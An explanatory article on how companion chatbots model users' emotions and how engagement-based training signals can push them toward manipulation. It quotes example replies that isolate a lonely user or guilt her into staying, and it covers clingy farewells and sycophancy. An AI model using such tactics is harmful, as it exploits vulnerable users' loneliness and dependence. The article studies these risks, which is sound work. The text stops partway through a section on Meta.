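# Manipulation risks of adaptive emotional models in companion AI

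## What is an adaptive emotional model, and when does adapting to a user become manipulation?

A companion chatbot is a program that talks with a person over weeks or months as a friend, partner or confidant. Most now run on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Gemini. An adaptive emotional model is the part of the chatbot that estimates how a particular user feels, retains that estimate and uses it to shape replies. It may be a set of numbers, written notes, or a pattern inside the language model that no engineer wrote down. It lets a companion return on Tuesday to a worry that the user mentioned on Sunday. The same information would help anyone who wanted to exploit that worry, and companies that run companions often earn more when people keep talking.

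People grew fond of chatbots long before adaptive emotional models existed. ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, had no model of its users' feelings, yet some users came to believe it understood them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes this "ELIZA effect" as reading more empathy or intelligence into a program than its workings justify. The effect arises from how users interpret the program. An adaptive emotional model adds replies that change with what the system has recorded about a particular user.

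### Who uses companions

Definitions of companion AI differ mainly in whether they count general chatbots. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes companion applications as systems designed to form ongoing personal relationships through extended conversation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) likewise examines only apps marketed for such relationships, though it acknowledges that people use ChatGPT in the same way. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out that companions and assistants increasingly share one architecture, so a companion's relational purpose sets it apart. On that view, companion AI is any chatbot that its maker designed, or its user has adopted, for an ongoing personal relationship.

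The wider definition fits the usage figures better. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adult internet users had turned to a language model for social or emotional purposes in the previous six months. Those purposes include amusement, which inflates the number. Only 20% of this group, or roughly one in twenty adult internet users, had turned to AI when lonely. In the same six months, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters.

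Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), from the same month, reports that 35% of American adults had ever tried a companion app and that 8% called themselves frequent users. The 35% figure is oddly higher than the share who had recently used any chatbot socially. Part of the gap arises because the Verasight figure covers use at any time, not just recent use, and some respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

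British figures show a similar pattern. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 20.2% of 2,002 adults had used a companion platform, though nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. The 20.2% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because the sample came from an online panel in which 92.7% had used a language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC. Among people who used chatbots every week, 31% sought personal or emotional support from them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Across the whole sample, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. They put use of general-purpose systems at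 68% and of purpose-built companions at 5%.

Even people who describe their AI use as social mostly talk to general chatbots. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports that in a sample of 467 such adults, 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion and 19.7% named a dedicated app. Dedicated apps still have many users. Replika's maker claimed more than 40 million in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), although that total doesn't show how many people came back.

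### Scoring a feeling

Psychologists call a person's moods and emotions affect. Researchers often score it on three scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant; arousal, from calm to excited; and dominance, from powerless to in control. For example, a user might write, "My sister forgot my birthday again. It's fine, I'm used to it." On scales from −1 to 1, a reader might score this message −0.6 for valence because the event hurt, −0.4 for arousal because the tone is flat, and −0.5 for dominance because "I'm used to it" suggests the user no longer expects to change anything.

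The numbers are illustrative, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. Software that took "It's fine" literally would score valence near zero. If the user had written that she was about to call her sister and confront her, valence would hardly change but arousal and dominance would rise, a difference that a single scale from sad to happy would miss.

### Where the model of a user sits

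A user-affect model is the information a system holds about how a particular user feels and reacts. The most visible kind is a set of numerical scores, like the ones above, that a developer can look up. Software outside the language model stores these scores, updates them as messages arrive, and turns them into instructions, such as to answer gently when valence is low.

Written memory is text or data about the user that the system stores between conversations and feeds back to the language model. A note might read "Low on Sundays. Sister is a sore point." The system can add notes during a chat or after it. Notes can record causes and history that three scores cannot. They can also record the user's reactions, and a note such as "stays longer when I say I missed her" describes a way to influence her.

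The third place is the language model itself. As it processes text, the model computes intermediate numbers called activations. The birthday message may produce activations that correspond to hurt even though nobody asked the model to estimate the user's mood. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites some evidence that language models represent the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text, but notes that other researchers contest it. Researchers can look for such representations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as a user's mood, from the activations.

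Activations change with every word, and a system normally discards them afterwards. The weights change only when the developer retrains the model, usually for many users at once. So if a companion's replies seem to suit a user better in June than they did in March, either the system has more stored material or the developer has changed the model.

Researchers can vary a model's memory of a user and its manner of replying independently. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a model with or without access to their earlier chats. Separately, they made the model more or less relationship-seeking by adding a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to its activations. The vector changed how the model replied but not its stored record of the chats.

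A forecast of a person's future feelings is also more powerful than a record of past ones. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose systems with a "personal world model" that would predict a person's later states under alternative interventions. They intend these systems for care, such as working out why an older person missed a dose of medicine, and they reject engagement as a measure of success. But a forecast of how a user will respond to each possible reply is equally useful to an operator who wants to keep her online.

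Estimate drift occurs when the user-affect model becomes less accurate, as when the note about the sister remains after she and the user have reconciled. Behaviour drift is change in how a companion answers the same message as its history with the user grows, and it can happen even when the model is accurate.

### How reactions reach the weights

A training signal is data that a developer uses to change a system's behaviour. For a companion AI, it might be a thumbs-up, another message from the user, or a visit the next day. The last two measure engagement, meaning how long, how often and how persistently people use a product. All three are proxies for something harder to observe. A user who returns every night may enjoy the conversations or may have nobody else to talk to.

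Ratings are scarce and return visits come late, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the signal. It takes in a conversation and a candidate reply and outputs a score. In a common version, people compare pairs of replies, and the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A gap of 1 corresponds to about a 73% chance that the higher-scoring reply is preferred. Developers can use the scores during training, or during a chat to choose among candidate replies. Choosing among replies changes what the user reads without changing the language model's weights.

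In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Bengio and colleagues note that newer forms of the technique reward correct solutions to problems, whereas earlier ones aimed at following instructions and natural conversation. Comforting a lonely user has no correct solution to reward, so a companion's developer must rely on what people approve of or do next.

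Carroll and colleagues argue that, without other constraints, training on approval probably creates an incentive to win approval by any means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that optimising too heavily for approval can make models deceptive or sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It is rewarded most with gameable users, who can be led to give positive feedback by a harmful reply.

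### Three replies to a lonely message

Carroll and colleagues are concerned with manipulation that no designer intended, and they describe it along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They distinguish it from persuasion, in which a person knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it, and from coercion, in which the person knows but does not assent. Comfort is different again, because it need not aim to change anyone's mind.

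A user might write on a Sunday night, "Nobody's texted me all weekend. Guess it's just you and me." The companion's software detects loneliness, and its memory contains the note about her staying longer. The companion could comfort her: "That sounds like a long weekend. Do you want to talk about it?" It could openly try to persuade her: "You felt better after seeing Priya last month. I think you should message her tonight." Or it could reply, "They don't understand you the way I do. I get lonely too when you leave." Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that behaved like this third example, presenting themselves as the only ones who could truly understand the user and expressing needs of their own.

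Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. One way to find an incentive is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action, through a change in the person, to the reward. If the operator rewards continued chat, the third reply has such a path because it makes the user trust her friends less, so she keeps typing. The comforting reply has one too, because people who feel heard also keep typing. The suggestion about Priya may end the session and lose reward, but it could gain reward if the operator instead based the reward on how the user said she was a week later. The incentive therefore depends on the training signal as much as on the words, and its presence alone does not distinguish comfort from manipulation. A system with an incentive may also fail to learn the behaviour if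 it has too little data or training.

In this framework, a system can have intent without a human-like mind, as long as it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective. Ashton, one of the paper's authors, had earlier proposed stricter conditions: alternatives exist, the system can observe the result, it foresees that the action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. For the third reply, other replies were available and the logs record whether the user stayed, but foresight is harder to establish. An experimenter could change the consequences so that claims of loneliness drove users away, retrain the system, and see whether it stopped making those claims. If it did, that would be evidence that the system adapts towards a goal, though it would hardly prove that the system had a plan in any single conversation.

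Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The user knows she is talking to software and can read every word. She can see the aim of the reply about Priya in its wording. In the third reply, she sees a lonely companion but not that a note about her habits helped select the line. The comforting reply would be covert in the same way if the same note had selected it. Asking users what they noticed is a poor measure of covertness, because they may misunderstand the system or tend to answer yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but cautions against tying the two too closely. A user may know that an app flatters her to keep her there and still stay.

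Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition to the third reply requires choosing an alternative, which could be the comforting reply, silence, or never having installed the app. One such line on one Sunday probably does little, but months of them might weaken her friendships and strengthen her attachment, an emotional bond with the companion that researchers measure, for example, by distress at separation. Dependence is attachment that persists even though it brings harm or no benefit. Carroll and colleagues also mention influence that bypasses deliberation for a good end, such as organ-donation defaults, which some people would call both manipulative and beneficial.

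When engagement is the reward, the third reply meets the tests of incentive and covertness, and with repetition it plausibly meets the test of harm, but whether it meets the test of intent remains open. The comforting reply could meet some of the same tests with identical wording if the system had learned to offer comfort only in ways that kept the user from going to bed. The messages that some apps send when a user says goodbye raise the same difficulty. Judging such cases requires knowing what the system had stored and what its training rewarded, in addition to the transcript.

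### Whether manipulation requires intent

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, even between humans. Carroll and colleagues cite one account that defines manipulation as intentional and another, by Baron, that requires only pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means. The argument for requiring intent in machines is that accidents would otherwise count as manipulation. During training, a system tries out replies partly at random, and it may once produce a reply that is covert, harmful and rewarded without learning to repeat it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* keeps the intent requirement for this reason, and the Act itself refers to techniques used "purposefully".

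However, nobody has agreed on how to measure intent in a language model or how much of it should count, so a rule that depends on intent could leave a harmful pattern untouched while experts argue about the model's internal workings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a definition based on covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, with no separate test of planning or harm.

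The argument against requiring intent is stronger for companions. A single reply that seems manipulative could be an accident, but an operator can check thousands of conversations to see whether the line recurs and whether training favours it. Manipulation can then be defined as influence that a system is rewarded for, that works covertly or around the person's judgement, and that the person would not endorse if they saw how it worked. The last condition replaces a general theory of harm. It draws on a suggestion by Carroll and colleagues that platforms ask people how they want to be influenced and, after a change, whether they approve of it. They concede that this does not remove value judgements. Asking people also has a particular weakness with companions, because a companion that has changed what someone wants may also have changed their answer.

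## How does a companion record and update what a user feels?

Microsoft released XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that tracked its users' moods, in China in May 2014, years before large language models became common. XiaoIce had the persona of an 18-year-old girl and reached more than 660 million users within a few years. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how it sorted what it inferred about a user into labelled fields. Companions now do similar work with a language model and written memory, but they label far less of what they record.

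### XiaoIce and its labelled fields

When a message arrived, XiaoIce first rewrote it so that it made sense on its own. If a user who had been discussing a singer called Ashin wrote "I don't like him", the software replaced "him" with "Ashin". Classifiers then recorded the topic, the intent (one of 11 types, such as a greeting or a request), the user's opinion of the topic, and the user's emotion (one of five labels, such as happy, sad or angry). They also recorded how the emotion had changed during the conversation. If XiaoIce recognised the account, it added a stored profile with the user's age, gender, interests, occupation and personality.

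A second form described the reply that XiaoIce was about to give, including the sentiment it should express. In one example, the user's form shows a mood moving from sad and nervous to neutral, while the form for the reply says "happy". Together these made up the dialogue state:

s = (Q_c, C, e_Q, e_R)

The software's state consisted of the rewritten message (Q_c), the conversation so far (C), the form about the user (e_Q) and the form for the reply (e_R). The software used this state to choose a skill, such as a comforting routine for an extremely negative message, and then to generate and rank candidate replies. The working memory that held the emotion labels started empty at each session, while the profile carried over.

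Zhou and colleagues, who designed XiaoIce, treated chat as a series of decisions and set conversation-turns per session as the reward. XiaoIce averaged 23. They knew that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen one session but drives people away later, so they averaged over millions of users and periods of one to six months. They also improved the system by trial and error, with A/B tests and many hand-written rules, so no single algorithm pushed the whole chatbot towards longer sessions. One component changed the subject when a user's answers became dull, and it added half a turn to the average general chat. In their example, a user says he is going to bed, and XiaoIce steers the conversation to a song.

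The emotion tracking had a less obvious effect. When Microsoft tested the module on the social network Weibo, turns per session did not change significantly. Active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, and Zhou and colleagues credit the module with much of XiaoIce's growth. But growth over time is weaker evidence than a difference between users with and without the module, because publicity or a new feature could also have attracted people.

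### From one message to a running estimate

A current system can use a language model in place of XiaoIce's classifiers. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes PAIR, a companion that does this with prompts based on appraisal theory, the view that emotions arise from how people judge events against their goals. One prompt has the model assess what an event meant to the user, what she wanted and expected, how reality differed, and how well she could cope. The model then returns emotion labels, an intensity, and scores for valence, arousal and dominance. It also predicts how she will feel after the advice it proposes.

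To choose the prompts, three researchers contributed 30 events from their own lives or those of people close to them, then ranked the model's interpretations without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The two prompts that included appraisal ranked above a plain request and a prompt modelled on neuroscience alone. The appraisal-only prompt tended to rank higher on simple events, and the prompt that combined appraisal with neuroscience ranked higher on events with several parts, so PAIR chooses between them.

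A single score is noisy, however. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, describe a method called DyAffect that attaches a confidence to each score and combines the scores into a running estimate. Three of the five authors work for ZifaCorp, which develops companion and memory technology, and the other two did the work as interns there. *ZifaMem* gives the method in full, so a reader can follow one number through it.

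DyAffect keeps two values for each of the three affect scales: the current state s and its recent trend h. When a message arrives with observed score v and confidence c, the update runs as follows:

- Prediction: pₜ = sₜ₋₁ + ωₜhₜ₋₁
- Error: εₜ = vₜ − pₜ
- Gain: gₜ = g₀ + βcₜ + γχₜ + δρₜ
- New state: sₜ = pₜ + gₜεₜ
- New trend: hₜ = ηhₜ₋₁ + (1 − η)(sₜ − sₜ₋₁)

The trend weight ω sets how much of the recent movement the system carries into its next prediction. The gain g sets how far the system adjusts its estimate when a new reading differs from that prediction. The gain starts from a minimum g₀ and rises with confidence. It gets an extra increase, χ, when the user explicitly announces a change or the system detects one with high confidence, and another, ρ, when valence changes sign with enough confidence. The trend memory η sets how slowly the trend changes. The software clips predictions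 and states to the range from −1 to 1 and keeps the gain between fixed limits.

Suppose the user whose sister forgot her birthday has a valence estimate of −0.4 and a trend of −0.1, so she has been getting a little sadder. With a trend weight of 0.5, the system predicts −0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.45 for her next message. She writes, "She rang! We talked for an hour", and the language model scores this +0.3. The error is 0.3 − (−0.45) = 0.75.

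These settings and the resulting gain are illustrative. Suppose the minimum gain is 0.1, high confidence adds 0.3, and the two signs of a real change add 0.1 each, for a total gain of 0.6. The new state is −0.45 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.0. With a trend memory of 0.7, the new trend is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.05. One message has moved the estimate from sad to neutral and turned the trend slightly upward.

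With a gain of 0.1, the same message would have moved the estimate only to about −0.38, and the trend would have stayed negative at about −0.06. The companion would still treat her as being in a low and worsening mood after she had shared good news. If every later message also scored +0.3, the estimate would not rise above zero until the ninth message.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) shows a similar effect in a chatbot's own simulated mood. Subaharan gave the mood momentum and ran a scripted 25-turn conversation that becomes hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. With momentum at 0.8, valence turned positive again at about turn 14 in all five runs, but at 0.95 it never did. The test used one script and one small model, but the mood failed to recover mostly because of the arithmetic of the update rule, which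 would work the same way on an estimate of a user's feelings.

A high gain has the opposite problem. If the language model had misread a sarcastic "great, thanks" as +0.3, a gain of 0.6 would have erased an accurate estimate of hurt in one step. DyAffect relies on the confidence score to distinguish the two cases, so a wrong reading distorts the estimate most when the model is confident in it.

### What goes into long-term memory

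ZifaMem stores the history behind a score, such as the sister's forgotten birthday and her later call, in four layers: a buffer of recent messages, summaries of each session, a store of episodes that seemed worth keeping, and a general description of the user. A session summary enters the store of episodes if it passes this test:

promote if importance ≥ 0.5, or if the session had an emotional peak

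The second condition is a yes-or-no flag. A session that scores low on importance is still stored if the user had an outburst during it. This makes sense for a companion, because a friend who forgot a breakdown would seem careless. But the rule also overrepresents crises in what the system remembers. Suppose a user has 30 evening chats, three of them in the middle of a crisis. All three are stored. If six of the other 27 pass the importance test, crises make up a third of the stored episodes but only a tenth of the chats. Peaks of joy would also set the flag, but people who turn to a companion for comfort presumably talk to it about more bad nights than good ones.

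Retrieval can tilt the balance further. When the user writes, ZifaMem ranks stored episodes by this score:

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance

Similarity measures how closely the episode matches the new message. The system calculates strength from the episode's age, how often it has been accessed, its importance, and the emotional information stored with it. Importance therefore counts twice, and emotion can as well.

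Suppose the user asks what to cook for a friend. An old chat about recipes might have similarity 0.9, strength 0.4 and importance 0.5, which gives a score of 0.61. A night when she panicked about the same friend might have 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives 0.66, so it ranks first. The software then pastes the top episodes into the prompt, and the language model answers the cooking question with a record of that night in its context.

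Fang and colleagues intend the system to keep and recall emotional episodes more often, but they did not test it without the emotion tags to see what difference the tags make. Under these rules, crises will be over-represented, but nobody has yet measured by how much in real users' memories.

Summaries can also omit whether an event was real or fictional. In a test of telling fiction from reality, Google's Gemini answered correctly 10 percentage points less often with ZifaMem's memory than with the full chat history. Fang and colleagues think that compressing a chat into plain statements may remove the fact that the user was role-playing. The companion could then later offer condolences to a user who had only played a grieving widow.

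### Which parts improved the replies

The company's experiments compared ZifaMem with the simplest alternative, giving the language model the whole chat history. Another model, DeepSeek-v4, judged the answers, and no users took part. On emotional intelligence, scored from 1 to 5, ZifaMem raised the average across four language models by 0.42 from 3.70, a gain of 11.4% (95% confidence interval 6.3% to 17.1%). Two of the four models accounted for most of the gain, and a separate run on Gemini showed no difference.

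Fang and colleagues then added an older component that they call an emotion state machine. It adjusts a simulated mood for the companion after each message and puts a description of that mood into the prompt. The results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were:

| Test | Full chat history | ZifaMem memory | Change from adding the mood component to ZifaMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying true to a persona | 0.561 | 0.798 | −0.026 |
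| Following preferences on content | 0.492 | 0.634 | −0.020 |
| Following preferences on style | 0.512 | 0.663 | +0.004 |
| Telling fiction from reality | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.000 |
| Emotional intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.628 | 4.263 | −0.119 |

The first four rows give the share of answers that passed. None of the changes in the last column differs reliably from zero. The two preference tests had 246 cases each and could have missed a gain of at most about three to five percentage points. The emotional intelligence test had only 52 cases and could have missed a larger gain. Without ZifaMem's memory, the mood component helped Claude on some tests but worsened Gemini's emotional intelligence score by 0.35.

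DyAffect, which does track the user, was tested on 96 invented scenarios. It beat a version that used only the latest message by 17 wins to 2, with 19 undecided, so recent history helped. In the main test, against a much simpler confidence-weighted average of the last three scores, it won 12 times and lost 20, with 28 undecided. This doesn't show that DyAffect is worse, because the gap could be chance and the judge often changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. But the test found no benefit from DyAffect's extra equations over the simple average.

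ZifaMem performed about the same as Mem0, an existing open memory system, at following style preferences. Simply searching the old chats and pasting in the best-matching passages beat ZifaMem by 11 percentage points on both preference tests, probably because a summary loses the user's exact words. Fang and colleagues set the rules for these comparisons in advance and reported the failures, which gives some reason to trust the gains they claim.

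### Where most of the record sits

If deleting a mood variable barely changes the replies, the language model could probably work out most of what the variable held from elsewhere. Fang and colleagues suggest this explains Claude's results, because the memories already contain the events and preferences from which the model can infer a suitable tone. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and their variable described the companion's mood, not the user's. DyAffect's failure to beat three recent scores suggests the same for the user's mood. Much of the companion's model of the user's feelings is therefore probably in written memory and in what the language model computes as it reads, outside any field labelled "emotion".

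Inspecting or correcting the record involves the notes in memory as well as the valence score. If a user asks the operator to reset her valence to zero, the note about her sister stays in memory, and the language model can infer the same hurt again when the software next puts that note into the prompt.

How easily a companion's record of a user's feelings can be inspected or changed depends on where it is stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes text in the prompt, activations, entries in an external store, and weights that a system continues to update after release. An operator can open, revise or delete a single entry in an external store. Activations are specific to one model, and it is difficult to read or edit individual facts in them. Weights are even harder to inspect or edit because the influence of one experience spreads through many of them.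 Instead of retraining a whole model, developers can add small sets of extra weights and update those from new experience. A companion with a separate set for each user could respond to that user's moods without keeping a note that the user could read or delete.

### Averaging feelings about one thing at a time

Lu and Li (2025), in *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents*, take a different approach and record feelings about particular things. A user has one entry for the taste of coffee and another for its packaging. Each entry holds a positive, a negative and a neutral score, which the language model supplies, and a weight W for the evidence so far. A new message with evidence strength S changes the scores like this:

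new score = (W × old score + S × score from the message) / (W + S)

The weight then grows by S. DyAffect calls S / (W + S) the gain, and it shrinks as the history grows. In one of DyAffect's tests, the entry for the taste of coffee reached a positive score of 0.86 with a weight of 22.4. If the user then said that coffee tasted awful, in a message with a positive score of 0.1 and a strength of 1, the entry would fall only to 0.83. By the formula alone, it would take 21 such messages to bring the entry below 0.5. This hardly matters for coffee, but if the entry concerned a partner or a parent, the companion would be slowest to record a change in feeling for the users with the longest histories.

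Lu and Li instruct the language model to set the strength S according to emotional intensity, so a dramatic statement counts for more than a quiet one. This is a problem because someone who writes "I suppose I'm leaving him" may mean it more than someone who writes "I HATE him" after an argument.

Their system also cleans up its memory by measuring entropy, which is low when one score dominates and high when the three are nearly equal. With p standing for each score as a share of the total:

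H = −Σ p log₂ p

ZifaMem treats an emotional profile of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which has an entropy of about 0.57, as healthy. A more mixed profile of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of about 1.56. The system can discard new evidence with an entropy above 1.4, and it deletes old entries that stay uncertain and carry little weight. Over 500 messages, this kept memory 63.7% to 70.6% smaller than in a version without the weighted updates, though GPT-4 both generated the messages and judged the quality of the replies. These rules can also remove real ambivalence as if it were noise. If a woman loves her mother and dreads her calls, ZifaMem could lose that entry but would tend to keep the one about the night she cried about it.

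### The user's mood and the companion's mood

*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents Auri, a companion built for a messaging app. Auri also has scores for energy, valence and arousal, which resemble those in DyAffect but describe Auri's own state. The software gives Auri an invented daily life in which it studies, eats or goes to a concert. A demanding activity lowers its energy, and it then writes in a tired tone. Pleasant chats raise its valence, and a compulsory rest each night brings Auri back towards balance. The system stores what Auri knows about the user mainly as text, which it updates at the end of each day, for example with a note that she has finished an assignment and feels happy.

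Qin and colleagues tested Auri for up to two weeks at a time with 96 people aged 18 to 26. In one part of the study, 42 people used both the full version and a plain one that remembered facts but had no moods or daily life. On a scale where 3 means no emotional change after chatting, they rated the plain version 3.24 and the full version 3.67. They spent five days with the full version and two with the plain one, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

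In the other part, a group that began without Auri's moods rose from 3.20 to 3.93 after the moods were added. A group that had the full system throughout rose almost as much, from 3.17 to 3.83. Most of the first group's improvement therefore seems to come from getting used to Auri, or from something else that changed between the two weeks.

A companion's estimate of the user's mood can be wrong, and the user can correct it. Auri's own tiredness follows from its designers' rules about an imaginary concert, so nothing about the user could show it to be mistaken. The estimate of the user's mood and the companion's own mood can still affect each other. ZifaMem's older component changed the companion's mood according to how each of the user's messages would affect it, so that mood was partly a record of how the user had treated the companion. DyAffect keeps the two separate by letting the companion's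 state influence its style but not its estimate of the user.

Keeping the companion's own emotional state separate from its estimate of the user's protects the accuracy of that estimate but does little to stop the companion from pressuring the user. A companion could assess a user's loneliness perfectly and still tell her, because its own score is low, that it gets lonely when she leaves. Fang and colleagues warn developers against using such states to simulate distress or obligation that keeps a user engaged.

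### How accurate the record is

Tests of long-term memory suggest that systems recall facts about a user better than they track changes in that user. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,209 questions about 18 virtual users, whose conversations cover 15 months on average. Some questions test recall of plain facts. Others test whether a system can infer and update a user's traits, preferences and states ("user modelling"), or work out the order and causes of events in the user's life.

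One measure was F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer from 0 to 100. With retrieval of past sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 21.2 on user modelling and 27.6 on order and causes. The best open model, Mistral-24B, scored 16.4 and 18.4. F1 understates performance because correct answers lose points for using different words. When GPT-4o graded the meaning of the answers from 0 to 2, its own answers averaged 1.46 on plain facts, 1.19 on user modelling and 1.20 on order and causes. This is a moderate weakness, and newer models may have reduced it.

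More worryingly, GPT-4o's score for declining questions that the history could not answer fell from 1.67 to 1.30 when it received retrieved sessions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra material encouraged overconfidence. A companion that has stored a lot about a user may be more inclined to tell her how she feels without grounds for it. The grades need some caution because GPT-4o also played the users in a separate conversation test and, with access to past sessions, gave itself a perfect 5.00 for memory, personalisation and emotional support.

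*A-MBER* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, comes closer to what a companion has to do. It gives a model several generated sessions between a student and a counsellor and picks out one message. The model must judge how the student feels in that message, find the earlier messages that support the judgement and explain the link. For example, a polite "that's okay" might be disappointment if the counsellor's last suggestion failed. The test showed the clearest differences between kinds of memory when the feeling was implicit and its cause lay far back. Wen, Sun and colleagues are connected with Memory Bear, a memory system that stands to benefit from that finding.

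Unlike either benchmark, the PAIR study could compare the companion's estimates with what real people felt. For 14 days, 19 people used the companion and reported their own feelings before and after its guidance, over 1,093 sessions, or about four per person per day. The estimates matched the users' reports of valence and dominance more closely than their reports of arousal. This is plausible for a system that works from descriptions of events. "I missed the deadline" makes it fairly clear that something bad happened and that the writer had little control, but the writer could be frantic or numb.

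Quan and colleagues also found that the size of the error had little to do with whether people felt understood. Users felt understood when PAIR asked about their circumstances and acknowledged their emotions, which it could do even when its numbers were wrong. User satisfaction is therefore a poor check on the record's accuracy, and a developer who trains on ratings would face little pressure to fix the errors. Some participants corrected PAIR, but it later lost some of the corrections.

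## What do the training signals reward, and can they produce manipulation?

Developers can train on several kinds of user reaction, including ratings. Chai Research, Meta and OpenAI have published accounts of systems that learned from users' next messages, hearts and thumbs-ups, and each signal favoured a different kind of reply. These accounts cover deployed products, but they mostly measure engagement and tone. The clearest evidence that such signals can produce manipulation comes from an experiment in which language models simulated the users.

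### Chai's reward for another message

Chai Research runs an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company used its users' behaviour to choose replies. The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that Chai had fine-tuned on novels, because ordinary conversations made for bland replies. Chai then trained a much smaller reward model on millions of the chatbot's past replies. For a reply r, the reward model estimated:

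R(r) = P(engaging | conversation so far, r)

In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. Nobody asked users whether they felt engaged. For each new message, GPT-J produced four candidate replies and the app showed the one with the highest R. GPT-J's weights stayed the same, although Irvine and colleagues planned to fine-tune the chatbot on such data later.

They also tried a label based on the app's retry button, which lets a user ask for a different version of a reply. Under that label a reply succeeded if the user did not press the button. To compare the labels, they gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models, or with none, and followed them for thirty days. The gains over having no reward model were:

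| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10% of users would have returned on day 30 anyway, a gain of 30% makes it 13%.

The label that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. A user can apparently have a long conversation with a chatbot and not return to it the next week. The difference between the two highest retention figures could be due to chance, since each has a margin of error of ±4.5 points.

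The paper's abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in its text and tables is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. When only the reward model changed, the largest gain was about 51%. The paper is an unfinished preprint with "X%" in place of some results, so its exact figures may be unreliable. The direction of the effect is more certain because it appeared in repeated live tests.

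More data increased conversation length more than a bigger reward model did. Ten times as many past replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. A reward model that predicted explicit four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Chai's users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated.

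### Why a good goodbye counts as a failure

Suppose a companion sends a user ten replies one evening. After the ninth, she writes, "Night, I've got an early start." The companion answers, "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow", and she goes to bed. Chai's simplest label gives the first nine replies a 1 because she wrote back after each, and the tenth a 0 because she didn't. The tenth would also have got a 0 if the companion had insulted her and she had left in disgust.

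If a reply counts as a success only when the user sends another message, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure. Chai got better results from a stricter rule that required two more messages from the user. Under that rule, the second-to-last reply also counts as a failure, however helpful it was.

This can make the companion clingy when some replies are more likely than others to keep a departing user talking. The app compares candidate replies to the same message, so if a user were going to bed whatever the companion wrote, all four candidates should get the same low score. But if "Already? I was about to tell you something" gets another message from one user in three, and "Sleep well" from one in twenty, the reward model learns to prefer the first reply. These figures are illustrative, and Irvine and colleagues did not report how their system handled farewells, but the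 incentive follows from the label itself.

The retry label does not penalise goodbyes, since a user who goes to bed does not ask for another version of "Sleep well". Its retention gain was also roughly twice that of the write-back label. So Chai's own data contained a signal that improved retention without this penalty. Combining the labels restores the penalty, because a reply must then satisfy both.

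### Hearts and ten-minute replies at Meta

Meta trained a reward model on a reaction that users give deliberately, the heart emojis they leave on messages from its Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the researchers built a training set in which 10% of messages had one. The reward model predicted the chance that a reply would get a heart.

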